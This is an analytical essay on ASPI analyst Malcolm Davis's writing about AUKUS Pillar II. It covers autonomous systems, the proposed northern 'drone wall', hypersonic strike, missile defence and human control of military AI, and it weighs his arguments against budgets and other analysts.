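# Malcolm Davis on AUKUS Pillar II: artificial intelligence, autonomy and other advanced military technology

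## What Pillar II is, and why Davis gives it priority

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in September 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia is to acquire eight nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines by the 2040s, according to Broinowski's *AUKUS Pillar 2*, an Australian Parliamentary Library briefing of August 2024. Under Pillar II, the partners develop other advanced military technology together, from underwater drones to hypersonic missiles. Most public argument about AUKUS concerns the submarines. Malcolm Davis, a senior analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has argued since 2021 that Pillar II matters at least as much to Australia and could help it sooner.

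The official timetable explains the "sooner". *Shipbuilding woes and tired submarines* (Lowrey, 2026), a report for the broadcaster ABC, says Australia is due to get three American-built submarines in the 2030s and Australian-built ones from the 2040s. The first three will probably be second-hand, because in May 2026 the three defence ministers welcomed a proposal for Australia to take only Virginia-class submarines already in US service, instead of a mix of new and used ones, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026).

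### The technology areas

Broinowski traces Pillar II to The Technical Cooperation Program, an older research arrangement among the "Five Eyes" countries (the three AUKUS partners plus Canada and New Zealand). The AUKUS partners named four technology areas at the launch in September 2021 and added four more in April 2022. The table is based on a 2023 explainer by the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney.

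| Area | Added | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea capabilities | September 2021 | Surveillance and reconnaissance below the surface, including by uncrewed vehicles |
| Quantum technologies | September 2021 | Devices that exploit quantum effects, at first for positioning, navigation and timing |
| AI and autonomy | September 2021 (as AI alone) | Faster adoption of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and defence against an enemy's |
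| Advanced cyber | September 2021 | Protection of critical communications and operations systems |
| Hypersonics and counter-hypersonics | April 2022 | Manoeuvring weapons faster than five times the speed of sound, and the means to stop them |
| Electronic warfare | April 2022 | Tools for operating where an enemy contests or degrades the use of signals |
| Innovation | April 2022 | Links between the three countries' defence innovation bodies, and quicker use of commercial technology |
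| Information sharing | April 2022 | Wider and faster exchange of sensitive information on the agreed technologies |

The Australian Department of Defence now describes Pillar II only by its six technologies. Jason Van der Schyff and Courtney Stewart, also of ASPI, counted the same six in The Strategist's *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast* (2025) and treated innovation and information sharing as work that applies to all of them. Davis thinks even six is too many. The department also gives Pillar II a "particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives", so speed is the government's standard for it as well as Davis's.

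### Davis and his texts

Davis trained as a naval specialist and wrote his doctorate at the University of Hull on maritime and naval capability in Asia. According to ASPI's biography, he taught for seven years at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College before moving to the Australian Department of Defence in 2007. He worked there in Navy Headquarters and then in Strategic Policy Division until 2012. He then spent four years at Bond University studying the modernisation of China's armed forces, and joined ASPI in January 2016. He has since criticised how the Department of Defence, his former employer, buys equipment.

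Most of Davis's writing on Pillar II is in three texts. In *Technological Change and Future Security in the Indo-Pacific* (2021), a December conference paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, he argued that the technology half of AUKUS matters. He was much more worried when he returned to the subject in *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* (2025), published on 27 August in The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site. *Aligning for advantage* (2025), an ASPI report published that December, covers autonomous systems in the Australian Defence Force (ADF), and Pillar II is only one of the six subjects on which it makes recommendations. ASPI publishes such reports as their authors' personal views, and some of Davis's colleagues weigh the two pillars differently.

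### Denial and mass

The 2025 report rests on the strategy of denial, which the government set out in its 2024 National Defence Strategy (NDS). The strategy requires the ADF to defend Australia and the immediate region, to deter or defeat any attempt to project force against Australia through its northern approaches, and to protect the sea lanes on which the country's trade depends. Denial is meant to deter an adversary by persuading it that an attack would fail, rather than by threatening to retaliate afterwards. The ADF therefore has to be able to hit ships and aircraft far from the coast, and to keep doing so after it has taken losses.

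Davis doubts that the Australian Defence Force (ADF) could last through a long and intense war, because it lacks mass, meaning the quantity of usable forces and weapons. He rates the ADF as world class in skill and equipment, but writes that it has too few combat aircraft, ships, submarines and army vehicles. He blames decades of buying small numbers of complex crewed platforms, an approach that suited coalition operations abroad and a region without a serious threat.

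Davis gives a concrete example in an earlier article, The Strategist's *AUKUS* (2021). The navy's three Hobart-class destroyers have 48 missile launch cells each, or 144 in total. Tomahawk cruise missiles for striking land targets or ships have to share those cells with the missiles that protect the destroyers from air attack. More crewed ships would help, but Davis considers them too expensive and hard to staff from a small workforce. This is why so much of his later writing is about autonomous systems.

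### The argument of 2021

Three months after the AUKUS announcement, while headlines focused on the submarines, Davis called cooperation on newer technology "an arguably more important and immediate outcome". He listed AI, quantum technology, autonomous systems, hypersonics, cyber and space. His list differs slightly from Pillar II's official areas. Hypersonics became an official area four months later, and space never did, although Broinowski notes that ministers attached space surveillance to Pillar II in December 2023.

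Davis did not number his premises, but the paper needs these four:

1. The danger falls within this decade. In 2020 the Australian government dropped its old planning assumption that it would have ten years' warning of a major conventional attack. Davis added the growth of China's long-range missile forces and navy, and the possibility of a crisis over Taiwan "perhaps in the second half of this decade". This is a judgement about risk. The government document he relied on still called a high-intensity war in the region unlikely, only less remote than it had been in 2016.

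2. Large crewed platforms arrive too late to meet that danger. Davis described project cycles lasting decades, in which the services replace old equipment with similar numbers of newer but similar equipment. His counterexample was the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed combat aircraft that went from a concept on paper to a first flight in three years. The example has aged less well than the premise. The aircraft is now called Ghost Bat, and at the end of 2025 Davis himself reported that the air force had no official date for its initial operating capability. A quick prototype and a quick weapon are different achievements.

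3. Those platforms crowd out the alternatives. Davis feared that they would starve newer capabilities of money, skilled people and political support, and he named the nuclear-powered submarines among the projects that constrain investment in emerging technology. He gave no budget figures. The ones available since then do fit his worry. The United States Studies Centre found A$151.6 million for Pillar II over four years in Australia's 2023–24 budget, or about A$38 million a year. The usual estimate for the submarines, A$368 billion over 30 years, averages A$12.3 billion a year, more than three hundred times as much. The comparison exaggerates, since much relevant spending does not carry the Pillar II label: the same budget gave A$748 million to a new accelerator for defence technology. Nor does it prove crowding out, because money saved on submarines might have gone somewhere else entirely.

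4. The new technologies will have a decisive effect on how states fight. Here Davis pointed to Azerbaijan's use of drones against Armenian ground forces in 2020, and to hypersonic weapons that leave a defender very little time to react. He conceded that analysts disagree about how much hypersonic weapons will change. The drone evidence came from a short land war between neighbours, a long way from the distances and open water that Australia has to worry about.

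Even if all four hold, "more immediate" follows only if Pillar II itself delivers quickly, which the 2021 paper mostly took for granted. Van der Schyff and Stewart later agreed that Pillar II offers more immediate benefits than the submarines, but only once the partners fix serious shortcomings in how they run it. Bryce Barros, a non-resident Defence Fellow at ASPI, warned in its *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) that successful experiments do not by themselves deliver anything to military users. By August 2025 Davis was also worried about delivery, writing in The Strategist that the whole effort might end as a collection of good intentions.

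Davis's claim that Pillar II is "more important" is harder to defend. It implies that a fairly modest capability in 2028 is worth more to Australia than a very good one in 2040. That is right if war comes early, but if the 2030s stay peaceful, the submarines start to look like the better purchase. Nobody can know in advance which will happen. Pillar I could also help before Australia's own submarines arrive. The Australian Submarine Agency expects a rotating force of American and British submarines to begin operating from a base near Perth in 2027. Those boats could strengthen deterrence within the decade Davis worries about, though Australia will not command them.

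### Alongside the submarines or instead of them

John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen put the submarines first. In ASPI's *Undersea power* (2026), they call them the "operational centrepiece" of a wider system of people, industry, sensors and infrastructure that Australia would use to understand and protect the waters around it. Their main argument is that a nuclear-powered submarine can stay submerged, while a diesel-electric one has to come near the surface and raise a mast to run its engines and charge its batteries. A diesel-electric submarine does this a dozen times or more on a passage from Perth to Darwin, and each time it now risks detection by drones, Chinese satellites and AI that picks out anomalies. The Lowy Institute's *Deterring at a distance* considers which threats Australia most needs to defeat and reaches a similar conclusion, that nuclear-powered submarines would be central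 to countering invasion, stand-off attack or a naval blockade.

Some of the technologies in Pillar II could undermine this case. Broinowski reports that some analysts expect better sensing to make submarines easier to find within 10 to 15 years, roughly when Australia's would be entering service. Blaxland and Rosengreen reasonably reply that quieter designs have kept up with better sensors so far, and that an enemy would attack the cables, buoys and satellites that such sensing would depend on. They also note that China keeps building nuclear-powered submarines, but this is weaker evidence because navies have kept building vulnerable ships before.

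ASPI's two authors argue that A$12.3 billion a year is manageable at 1.6 per cent of federal spending, and note that it is about a fifth of the defence budget. For Davis's purposes, the share of the defence budget is the relevant figure, because Pillar II competes for money within that budget.

Davis and Blaxland and Rosengreen disagree less than the word "centrepiece" suggests. Blaxland and Rosengreen want Australia to judge AUKUS by what it builds before the first submarine arrives, and Davis could agree with that. They disagree about what happens if the submarines are late. A five-year delay would leave Blaxland and Rosengreen's system without its centrepiece, but it would strengthen Davis's case for hurrying Pillar II.

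At the other extreme, Gural (2025) proposes that Washington shelve the submarine sale and build AUKUS around the shared technology of Pillar II. His paper, *Too Big to Succeed*, was written for an American network that favours a restrained foreign policy. His best evidence is that American yards had been completing about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year since 2022 and would need to reach 2.33 to cover the sale to Australia. The later plan to transfer only used submarines does not solve this problem, because each one Australia receives is one fewer for the US Navy.

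Some of Gural's argument helps Davis. Gural expects the cost of the submarines to force cuts elsewhere in Australia's forces, which is the crowding-out premise again, and he notes that Pillar II's technologies closely match what Australia needs to keep an attacker at a distance. But he reasons from American interests. He thinks Australia is too far from the likely fighting to matter much, doubts that it would join a war over Taiwan, and calls it unnecessary to a coalition against China, though he would still keep American submarines based there. Little of that would appeal to Davis, who wants a stronger ADF. Sokolski (2025), in *It's time to ditch Virginia subs for AUKUS*, addressed a version of the proposal to Canberra, arguing that Australia should give up the Virginia-class purchase and spend the money on Pillar II.

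Davis has not asked for that in his three main texts or in the article of November 2021. He wants both pillars but ranks them by urgency. In 2021 he wrote that traditional warships, aircraft and ground forces would "remain highly important", and four years later he listed submarines among the things Australia has too few of. He comes closest to leaving submarines out in the fictional battle that opens a chapter of the 2025 report. It is set north of Australia in 2035, and uncrewed vehicles hunt the enemy's submarines, but no crewed Australian submarine appears by name.

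Davis does not oppose large, expensive platforms in principle. In November 2021 he described nuclear propulsion as "precious" technology and suggested in The Strategist that Australia, having secured it, should also ask Washington for the B-21 long-range bomber. This is hard to reconcile with his warning a month later that big platforms leave too little money and too few people for everything else.

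## AI and autonomous systems as a way to enlarge a small force

Davis wants the ADF to make up for its lack of mass by quickly buying large numbers of autonomous systems to fight alongside its crewed forces. Autonomous systems are vehicles and weapons that carry out tasks with little human direction, usually using AI. In the December 2025 report, he argues that the ADF lacks the money and people for a much larger crewed force. Industry can build autonomous systems faster and more cheaply than crewed ones, and using them puts fewer people at risk.

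Clark and Byrd, who studied the defence of Australia's northern approaches for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, also found the present ADF poorly suited to that task.

The claim about cost is less certain. In *How Australia could build a northern wall of drones* (The Strategist, November 2025), Davis put the proposed price of a Ghost Bat at US$8–10 million, compared with about US$88 million for an F-35 fighter. Australia could buy nine to eleven Ghost Bats for the price of one F-35, but the two aircraft cannot do the same work.

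*Australia’s Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential* (Ghost Fleet Journal, 2026) points out that people still have to prepare, check, maintain and recover an uncrewed vehicle. Davis does not estimate how many people a large autonomous force would need, which is a gap in his argument because it starts partly from a shortage of people. He does report an encouraging 2025 demonstration in which one operator aboard a radar aircraft controlled two Ghost Bats.

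### From "fire ants" to "precise mass"

Davis had already set out much of this argument in 2021. He borrowed the phrase "fire ant warfare" from Martin Libicki, an American analyst who suggested in the early 1990s that thousands of tiny networked sensors and projectiles could overwhelm conventional forces. Davis warned that an enemy's swarms might overwhelm Australian ships, aircraft and troops, with AI making tactical decisions faster than any person could. But he also thought Australia could use swarms of its own to escape its dependence on a few complex machines.

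By 2025 Davis was using a newer phrase, "precise mass", from Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Horowitz argues that commercial technology and cheap satellite services now let many more armed forces field large numbers of accurate weapons. The war in Ukraine had also replaced Azerbaijan's 2020 campaign as his main evidence. It is much better evidence because the fighting has lasted years and both sides have adapted, although most of it is still over land and at short range.

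Davis also changed his view of which systems were cheap. In 2021 his examples of the new approach included the Loyal Wingman aircraft and the US Navy's Orca, an extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) that he expected navies to buy in greater numbers because it cost less than a crewed vessel. In 2025 he placed the same aircraft, renamed Ghost Bat, and Ghost Shark, an Australian UUV of the same class as Orca, at the expensive end of the range. Prices may rise as concepts become weapons, which would be a problem for any plan that depends on low prices.

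### What Australia was buying

The 2025 report proposes a high–low mix of a few expensive, capable systems and many cheap ones. Davis supports Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark as the high end, but objects that Australia was buying little else and was treating uncrewed vehicles much as it had always treated crewed ones, as small fleets of complex machines. The low end would be cheaper vehicles in much higher numbers, for all three services. He found the army experimenting with drones and robotic vehicles but saw no sign that it was bringing a broad range of them into service.

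He drew his figures from the government's 2024 spending plan. It allowed between A$16.4 billion and A$21.4 billion for autonomous systems over the decade to 2033–34, mostly at sea and in the air, but only A$640 million of that, or 3 to 4 per cent, was approved investment. A low approved share early in a ten-year plan is not proof of neglect. In September 2025 the government signed a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion with Anduril Australia to deliver, maintain and keep developing Ghost Shark, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). The contract is worth more than two and a half times the sum approved in the 2024 plan.

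It also illustrates Davis's point about the high end. RNZ (2025) reported that Defence Industry Minister Pat Conroy promised "dozens" of vehicles. Even if that means 50, the contract averages A$34 million per vehicle, although that includes maintenance and development.

Ghost Shark has progressed quickly. The navy received the first one for testing and acceptance in early 2026, according to Ghost Fleet Journal, which rightly notes that acceptance does not mean the vehicle is ready for operations. In October 2026 Conroy announced three approved payloads, which eNCA's *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026) listed as up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and Altius aerial drones that can form swarms for reconnaissance and strike. In a statement reprinted in Luck's *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), he said the factory was delivering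 vehicles to the navy at an increasing rate. He gave no date for operational service, which Davis had reported could begin as early as 2026.

Ghost Bat is further from service, although it first flew in 2021. In February, Arthur (2026) reported in *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* that the air force was on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028. The aircraft has since made its first air-to-ground strike, less than a year after its first air-to-air missile firing, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026). Ten combat-capable aircraft would be useful, but too few to give the ADF mass.

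The government has made one clear move towards the low end. Its 2026 plan funds a fleet of Speartooth UUVs, which are smaller and cheaper than Ghost Shark, as Defence Connect's *2026 National Defence Strategy* reported.

### Brave1 and the "ecosystem"

Davis thinks the way Australia develops these machines matters more than which ones it chooses. He wants an "ecosystem" in which companies design and build a system, give it to military users, learn from its use and revise it, in a continuous cycle. Hardware revisions would take days or weeks, and software revisions would take hours. Modular designs would let engineers replace a sensor or weapon without redesigning the whole vehicle, and the ADF would replace vehicles regularly instead of paying to maintain each type for decades.

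Davis's model is Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative that connects military units with private developers. Developers get funding, expert advice and the chance to test products in combat. Units choose drones and electronic warfare equipment from an online marketplace, which Davis compares to Amazon, instead of going through a long official purchasing process. Ukraine has tried to cut the research and development cycle to a few months or even a few weeks.

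Davis finds Australia's Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA) too cautious by comparison. He says ASCA favours fairly mature technologies, pays for small numbers of prototypes and then leaves them to traditional procurement. He wants it to take on less mature ideas and accept that some will fail.

Ghost Shark complicates this criticism. ASCA adopted it as "Mission Zero", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *First Autonomous Undersea Vehicle ‘Ghost Shark’ Prototype Ready* (2024). Opening the factory, Conroy said in *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening* (2025) that the vehicle had gone from concept to reality in under three years, with all three prototypes on budget. Davis himself presents Ghost Shark's pace as a model for the army and air force, so the accelerator he criticises is associated with his best Australian example of speed. However, three prototypes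 of an expensive vehicle are the sort of project he says ASCA prefers, and one success does not show that ASCA could manage dozens of cheap, risky ones.

A more serious difficulty is that Brave1 works in a country at war. Ukrainian units find out within days whether a drone survives enemy jamming, and they use drones up so fast that factories always have orders. Australia lacks that constant demand and has to rely on exercises, which give slower and less reliable feedback. If a drone is out of date within months, a large peacetime stockpile is a poor investment. Davis partly answers this by asking for an industry that can keep manufacturing and revising many different systems at once. Australia would then have to pay for production capacity, even when it sits idle, as well as for the systems themselves, and Davis doesn't estimate what that capacity would cost.

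He also wants the three AUKUS countries to share this way of producing things under Pillar II, so that they build up their industries' ability to modernise equipment continuously as well as developing vehicles together. This is one of his more original suggestions, though he says little about how it would work. At a minimum, companies in one country would need to see and alter designs from another within weeks, and whether they can depends on the export rules. Australia's Department of Defence has adopted at least the vocabulary, publishing a science and technology strategy in July 2026 built around an "ecosystem", as described in Shephard's *Industry sees opportunity in Australia’s shift to networked undersea warfare*.

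### AI in command

Large numbers of machines raise the question of who controls them. In 2021 Davis argued that automation and high speed would make war too fast for human decision-makers, including political leaders, to manage, and that Australia therefore had to invest more in AI. In his fictional battle of 2035, a "silicon commander", an AI at headquarters, tests decisions against incoming intelligence and advises human officers. It also runs the complex movements of crewed and uncrewed forces at machine speed, which leaves people much less to decide than if it only advised them.

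Military writers describe human control in terms of a decision loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop supervises and can intervene. When humans are off the loop, they take no part. Davis wrote in 2021 that people were still in the loop for the systems Australia was acquiring or developing, and he expected a shift to on the loop. He feared that adversaries would make that shift sooner. He also feared that authoritarian states, which answer only to themselves, might go fully off the loop, though he gave no example of one that had.

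In the 2025 report, Davis accepts that Australia must meet its legal and ethical obligations, with humans on the loop or at least "starting the loop", which means directing a system to act. He also says that the focus on these obligations and a general caution about new technology slow the move to large-scale use of autonomous systems. He wants Australia to go faster while still meeting its obligations, but does not explain how.

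In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued for tighter limits on autonomous weapons, which, after a person activates them, select and attack targets without further human intervention, so the user does not know exactly what they will hit, or when or where. The ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For the rest, it proposed limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use where civilians are present, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off.

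Some of what Davis wants fits within those limits. A commander who starts the loop could restrict a group of drones to incoming missiles, inside a defined area, for two hours. The commander would make the judgement before launch, and the drones could then react at full speed within those restrictions. Supervision is harder to reconcile with his plans, because a person on the loop who cannot keep up with a swarm is not really supervising it. The problem is worse under water, where radio barely penetrates. Davis's fictional Speartooths are supervised as they converge on a submarine, which would be very hard to do in practice.

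Faster purchasing also raises a legal problem. Australia is a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. If engineers can change within hours how a weapon selects targets, lawyers and testers need to be able to check the change nearly as quickly. That seems feasible for small updates, but it would take money and staff, and Davis's ecosystem does not clearly provide for either.

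In his 2021 paper, Davis also warned that hypersonic weapons could leave leaders very little time to decide, which could lead to a loss of political control over their forces and to unintended escalation. The same danger applies to AI that fights at machine speed. Australian practice is cautious for now. In the Ghost Bat's first strike, the aircraft flew itself to a release position but dropped the bomb only after a Boeing operator on the ground authorised the attack.

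### The drone wall

Davis's most detailed proposal for using these systems is a "drone wall" across Australia's northern approaches. The name comes from Ukraine, where armed drones patrol a strip 10 to 15 km deep and attack Russian troops who enter it. The Australian version would mainly stop aircraft, missiles and drones over the sea. It would have to be roughly a hundred times deeper, because Davis has in mind distances well over 1,000 km.

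Ghost Bats would form the outer layer, using their sensors, long-range air-to-air missiles and jamming to find and defeat threats. The air force lists the aircraft's range as more than 3,700 km. Davis assumes it could fight between 1,200 and 1,850 km from base and still return. He writes that from the base at Tindal in the Northern Territory, it could operate as far as the Molucca and Bismarck seas. The nearest parts of both are roughly 1,600 km from Tindal, so a Ghost Bat limited to 1,200 km would not reach either, and one that could fight at 1,850 km would have little fuel left to patrol there. With ten aircraft, some always in transit or maintenance, the air force could keep only a few at that distance.

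Refuelling in the air would help, and Davis suggests the MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed tanker for the US Navy. But Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* puts the first production deliveries in 2029, and Ghost Bat cannot yet refuel in flight. The outer layer will probably have to operate without such tankers in the years that worry Davis most.

Davis wants much larger numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft behind the Ghost Bats, over the Arafura and Timor seas. Each would be built for a single role, such as interception, surveillance or electronic warfare. He calls this middle layer the mainstay of the wall and says its aircraft must be expendable. This layer is supposed to supply the plan's mass, but he describes it in the least detail, naming no aircraft and giving no price or range.

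Crewed fighters, supported by radar aircraft and tankers, would manage the wall from an inner layer and intercept whatever got through. Ground-based defences would protect key bases and other sites in the north. Davis assigns them the task of stopping ballistic missiles and faster cruise missiles, which the drones might be unable to stop, and small drones launched from civilian vessels near the coast. Those vessels would be hard to single out as targets because most ships in those waters are harmless.

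At sea, Ghost Sharks and Speartooths would work alongside uncrewed surface vessels to track enemy ships, and could attack them. Davis adds that the whole wall could switch quickly from defence to attack, against ships or forward bases. The wall would depend on satellite links and other communications that an enemy would try hard to break.

An essay on The Forge, an Australian Defence website for professional military education, cites the analyst Marcus Hellyer's argument that a fighter able to operate 1,000 km from base may have been enough in the 1980s, but that a potential adversary can now strike from 3,000 km away. Even the wall's outer layer would not reach a launcher at that distance. The wall could shoot at slower incoming missiles and make the approaches dangerous for ships, aircraft and drones. That would be a useful contribution to denial, but some way short of the protection the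 word "wall" suggests.

Davis himself described the most serious problem about ten weeks before he published the idea. In The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* (2025), he wrote that Australia's geography demands long range, high endurance and high performance, which could raise costs until Australia ended up "re-creating the existing force structure but with uncrewed systems". The cheap drones that work in Ukraine could not cross the Timor Sea and fight on the other side. Davis already considers Ghost Bat, for example, too costly to be expendable, and Boeing plans to add larger wings and internal weapon bays, according to D'Urso (2026), in *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat*. These changes are unlikely to make it cheaper.

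The problem is probably less severe under water. A UUV can travel slowly and does not have to burn fuel to stay up, which is partly why Speartooth can combine a range of 2,000 km with what Davis calls a relatively low cost. A large vehicle can also carry small ones most of the way, as Ghost Shark now can with its Altius drones. This gives short-range weapons a long reach, but the capacity of an expensive fleet limits their number. An air defence patrol benefits less from either method because it has to stay aloft for hours and move quickly when a threat appears.

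## Cutting Pillar II to three priorities: autonomy, strike and missile defence

Davis raised that cost problem in an article mainly about the length of Pillar II's list. Two days earlier, Abraham Denmark and Charles Edel had called Pillar II "too broad and unfocused" in *The AUKUS Inflection*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Denmark had helped set up AUKUS while advising the US secretary of defense. The paper recommended concentrating on autonomy, long-range strike and integrated air defence. Davis endorsed all three in *The Strategist* and repeated them in his December report.

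### The case for a shorter list

Davis argues that Pillar II spreads money and attention over too many technologies to give Australia an advantage while it still matters, in the second half of this decade. He says the partners should choose a few and get them into service. Davis reported that Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's adviser on AUKUS, acknowledged at an ASPI event in 2025 that there were too many priority areas.

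Denmark and Edel cite the 2025 Maritime Innovation Challenge as an example of how thin the effort had become. This competition for companies offered at most US$8 million and was really three national competitions running in parallel.

A shorter list would not fix that by itself. Australia had budgeted A$38 million a year under the Pillar II label, which is about A$6 million for each of six technologies or A$13 million for each of three. Neither sum buys much military equipment. A shorter list would probably help more by letting officials concentrate their time, which is harder to increase than a budget.

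The three priorities are also very broad. Autonomy covers AI and undersea vehicles, strike includes hypersonic weapons, and missile defence includes counter-hypersonic systems and the electronic warfare used to defeat drones. Only quantum technology and cyber clearly fall outside, so the partners could adopt Davis's list and continue most of their current work. Denmark and Edel recognised this problem and also asked for two or three "marquee capabilities", specific things that forces could use, but Davis's article doesn't name any. Barros, in his brief for ASPI, proposes starting from a shared military problem instead of a technology.

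The CSIS paper also attributes Pillar II's slow progress partly to trying to build a three-country innovation "ecosystem" before choosing specific capabilities. Davis wants Pillar II to build ecosystems for autonomous systems. The two views are compatible if the partners choose a vehicle first and build the ecosystem around it, but Davis does not specify that order.

Davis acknowledged that missile defence was not a Pillar II area, so his proposal would add a new field while cutting others. The programme's history is a reason for caution. It had already grown from four areas to eight, and Denmark and Edel wrote that it expanded before it produced tangible results. War on the Rocks also complained that it had been vague from the outset. The addition is smaller than it looks because defence against hypersonic weapons was already on the list, but it still brings in a large and expensive field.

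### Long-range strike and hypersonic weapons

In arguing for strike, Davis first noted that China is deploying long-range hypersonic weapons that can hit ships and land targets. He called Australia's 2024 plans for long-range strike inadequate and wanted the AUKUS partners to speed up work on similar weapons and on defences against them. He was unsure whether Denmark and Edel meant speeding up existing American programmes, such as the Dark Eagle missile, or letting the other partners contribute project by project.

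Five times the speed of sound is about 6,174 km/h at sea level, or roughly 100 km a minute. A weapon at that speed covers 1,000 km in under ten minutes, while a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes more than an hour. Long-range ballistic missiles are at least as fast, but they climb high and then follow a predictable arc, so radars can see them from a long way off and a computer can work out where an interceptor should meet them. A hypersonic glide vehicle flies lower and can turn, so the meeting point keeps moving.

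Flying lower also delays detection because of the curve of the Earth. A ship's radar mounted 20 m above the water cannot detect a glide vehicle at an altitude of 30 km until it is roughly 700 km away. That leaves the ship about seven minutes at the slowest hypersonic speed, and less in practice. Davis concluded in 2021 that ships would have no chance of intercepting such weapons unless satellites detected and tracked them early. He added that an enemy could attack those satellites first.

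Davis also reported that analysts disagreed about China's 2021 test of a glide vehicle at global range. Some compared it to Sputnik, while sceptics thought traditional ballistic missiles were a more effective way to deliver a warhead.

Australia contributes research and room for testing. Australian research on hypersonic flight dates to the 1960s, with much of it centred on the University of Queensland. The country also has wind tunnels and the Woomera test range in South Australia. Long, empty ranges are valuable for testing a weapon that travels 100 km a minute. According to ADBR's *High speed threats and opportunities*, Australia had collaborated with the United States for around 20 years when its government announced joint work on an air-launched hypersonic missile. The main joint programme was the Southern Cross Integrated Flight Research Experiment, or SCIFiRE, which led to the US Air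 Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile.

The United Kingdom joined in through a Pillar II agreement in November 2024 that pools the three countries' funding, facilities and experience (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon announces hypersonic testing pact with UK, Australia*). The partners set aside US$252 million for six test campaigns by 2028. A successful test in 2028 would leave little time to put a weapon into service before 2030, so hypersonic strike fits Davis's own deadline badly. Ordinary long-range missiles fit it much better, but Australia can buy those without Pillar II.

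Davis also warned in 2021 that a government unable to tell whether an incoming hypersonic weapon is nuclear or conventional may miscalculate, leading to unintended escalation. Australia has no nuclear weapons, which reduces this risk if the other side knows Australia fired. But in a coalition war, Chinese commanders might be unable to tell an Australian missile from an American one, or might not believe that either was conventional. Davis did not return to this problem in August 2025, when he urged the partners to develop hypersonic weapons faster.

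These weapons also open AUKUS to the charge of feeding an arms race. In the 2021 article *What are the new frontiers of war?*, an interviewee named Webb said after the announcement that "an arms race has been provoked", though Webb seemed to blame geopolitics more than the agreement. AUKUS did not start the race in hypersonic weapons, because China had deployed its DF-17 glide vehicle before the partnership had produced anything, but it could speed the race up. More allied missiles within reach of Chinese forces, or better Australian defences, would give Beijing a reason to build more missiles of its own. Davis's August 2025 article treats China's build-up as something to match and does not discuss how China might respond.

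### Missile defence and the missing interceptors

Integrated air and missile defence (IAMD) connects sensors to interceptors through a command network. The network combines data from many radars into a single picture and assigns each target to the weapon best placed to hit it, even if that weapon's own radar has not yet detected the target. Short-range weapons counter drones and cruise missiles, medium-range systems counter aircraft and some ballistic missiles, and stopping hypersonic weapons requires more advanced interceptors.

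Australia already had parts of such a system, including the Jindalee over-the-horizon radar network and a battle management project. It was also buying large numbers of the American SM-6 interceptor, according to an article in Defence Connect that argued for adding IAMD to Pillar II. But the United States Studies Centre's *Protecting the homeland* described the lack of effective ground-based air defence and an integrated system as the most critical gap in achieving Australia's strategic goals.

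In 2023 a government-commissioned review had called for faster work, but the government put off buying interceptor systems until after its 2026 spending plan. Davis objected that proven systems were available immediately. He also thought it wrong to leave the defence of Australia's northern bases to the United States, whose forces use them in growing numbers.

His complaint is strong, but it does not show that IAMD belongs in Pillar II. If Australia could have bought proven interceptors in 2025, the obstacle was a decision in Canberra about money and timing, which a technology partnership could not have made. Pillar II would be more useful for things that one country cannot easily buy, such as shared tracking data, joint production of interceptors and a defence against hypersonic weapons. Denmark and Edel see an opening in Golden Dome, President Trump's missile shield, and Davis agrees. But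 Golden Dome was still a proposal when they wrote, which made it a weak basis for a programme meant to deliver within a few years.

### The price of shooting down a drone

Cheap drones are a separate problem for missile defence. Davis points to Operation Spider's Web of June 2025, in which Ukrainian drones struck Russia's strategic bombers, and fears a similar attack on bases, fuel stores or radars in northern Australia. He argues that defenders must "flip the economics", because a force that fires expensive missiles at cheap drones will run out of money and missiles first.

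He quotes prices per shot from Andreas Schwer, the head of EOS Australia, but doesn't say which country's dollars they are in. The last column gives the cost of shooting down 100 drones, on the generous assumption that every shot hits.

| Weapon | Price per shot | Cost against 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | $500,000 to $1 million | $50 million to $100 million |
| Rocket | $15,000 to $25,000 | $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
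| Cannon round | About $150 | $15,000 |
| Laser shot | $1 | $100 |

EOS makes counter-drone weapons, including lasers, so it has an interest in these figures. The figures are also incomplete. A cannon usually fires many rounds at each target. At 50 rounds per drone, the cannon's total rises to $750,000, which is still less than the total for rockets. The price of a laser shot covers little more than electricity. If a laser weapon cost $10 million and shot down 100 drones in its lifetime, each kill would cost about $100,000, several times the price of a rocket. Lasers save money only if they fire often, and Australia would have to spread them over many sites that an enemy might never attack. Lasers also have a short range and work poorly in cloud or rain.

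The best shot is sometimes an expensive one. It makes sense to fire a $1 million missile to save a fighter worth US$88 million, but a defender who does the same for the next 99 drones will run out of missiles. Davis is right that Australia should not rely on missiles against drones. He concludes that directed energy is the best solution, but that does not follow from the prices. A mixture of jamming, guns, rockets and cheap interceptor drones looks safer. Corben, a research fellow at the United States Studies Centre, says Ukraine has survived Russia's long-range attacks partly by using drones as interceptors.

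### What Australia decided in 2026

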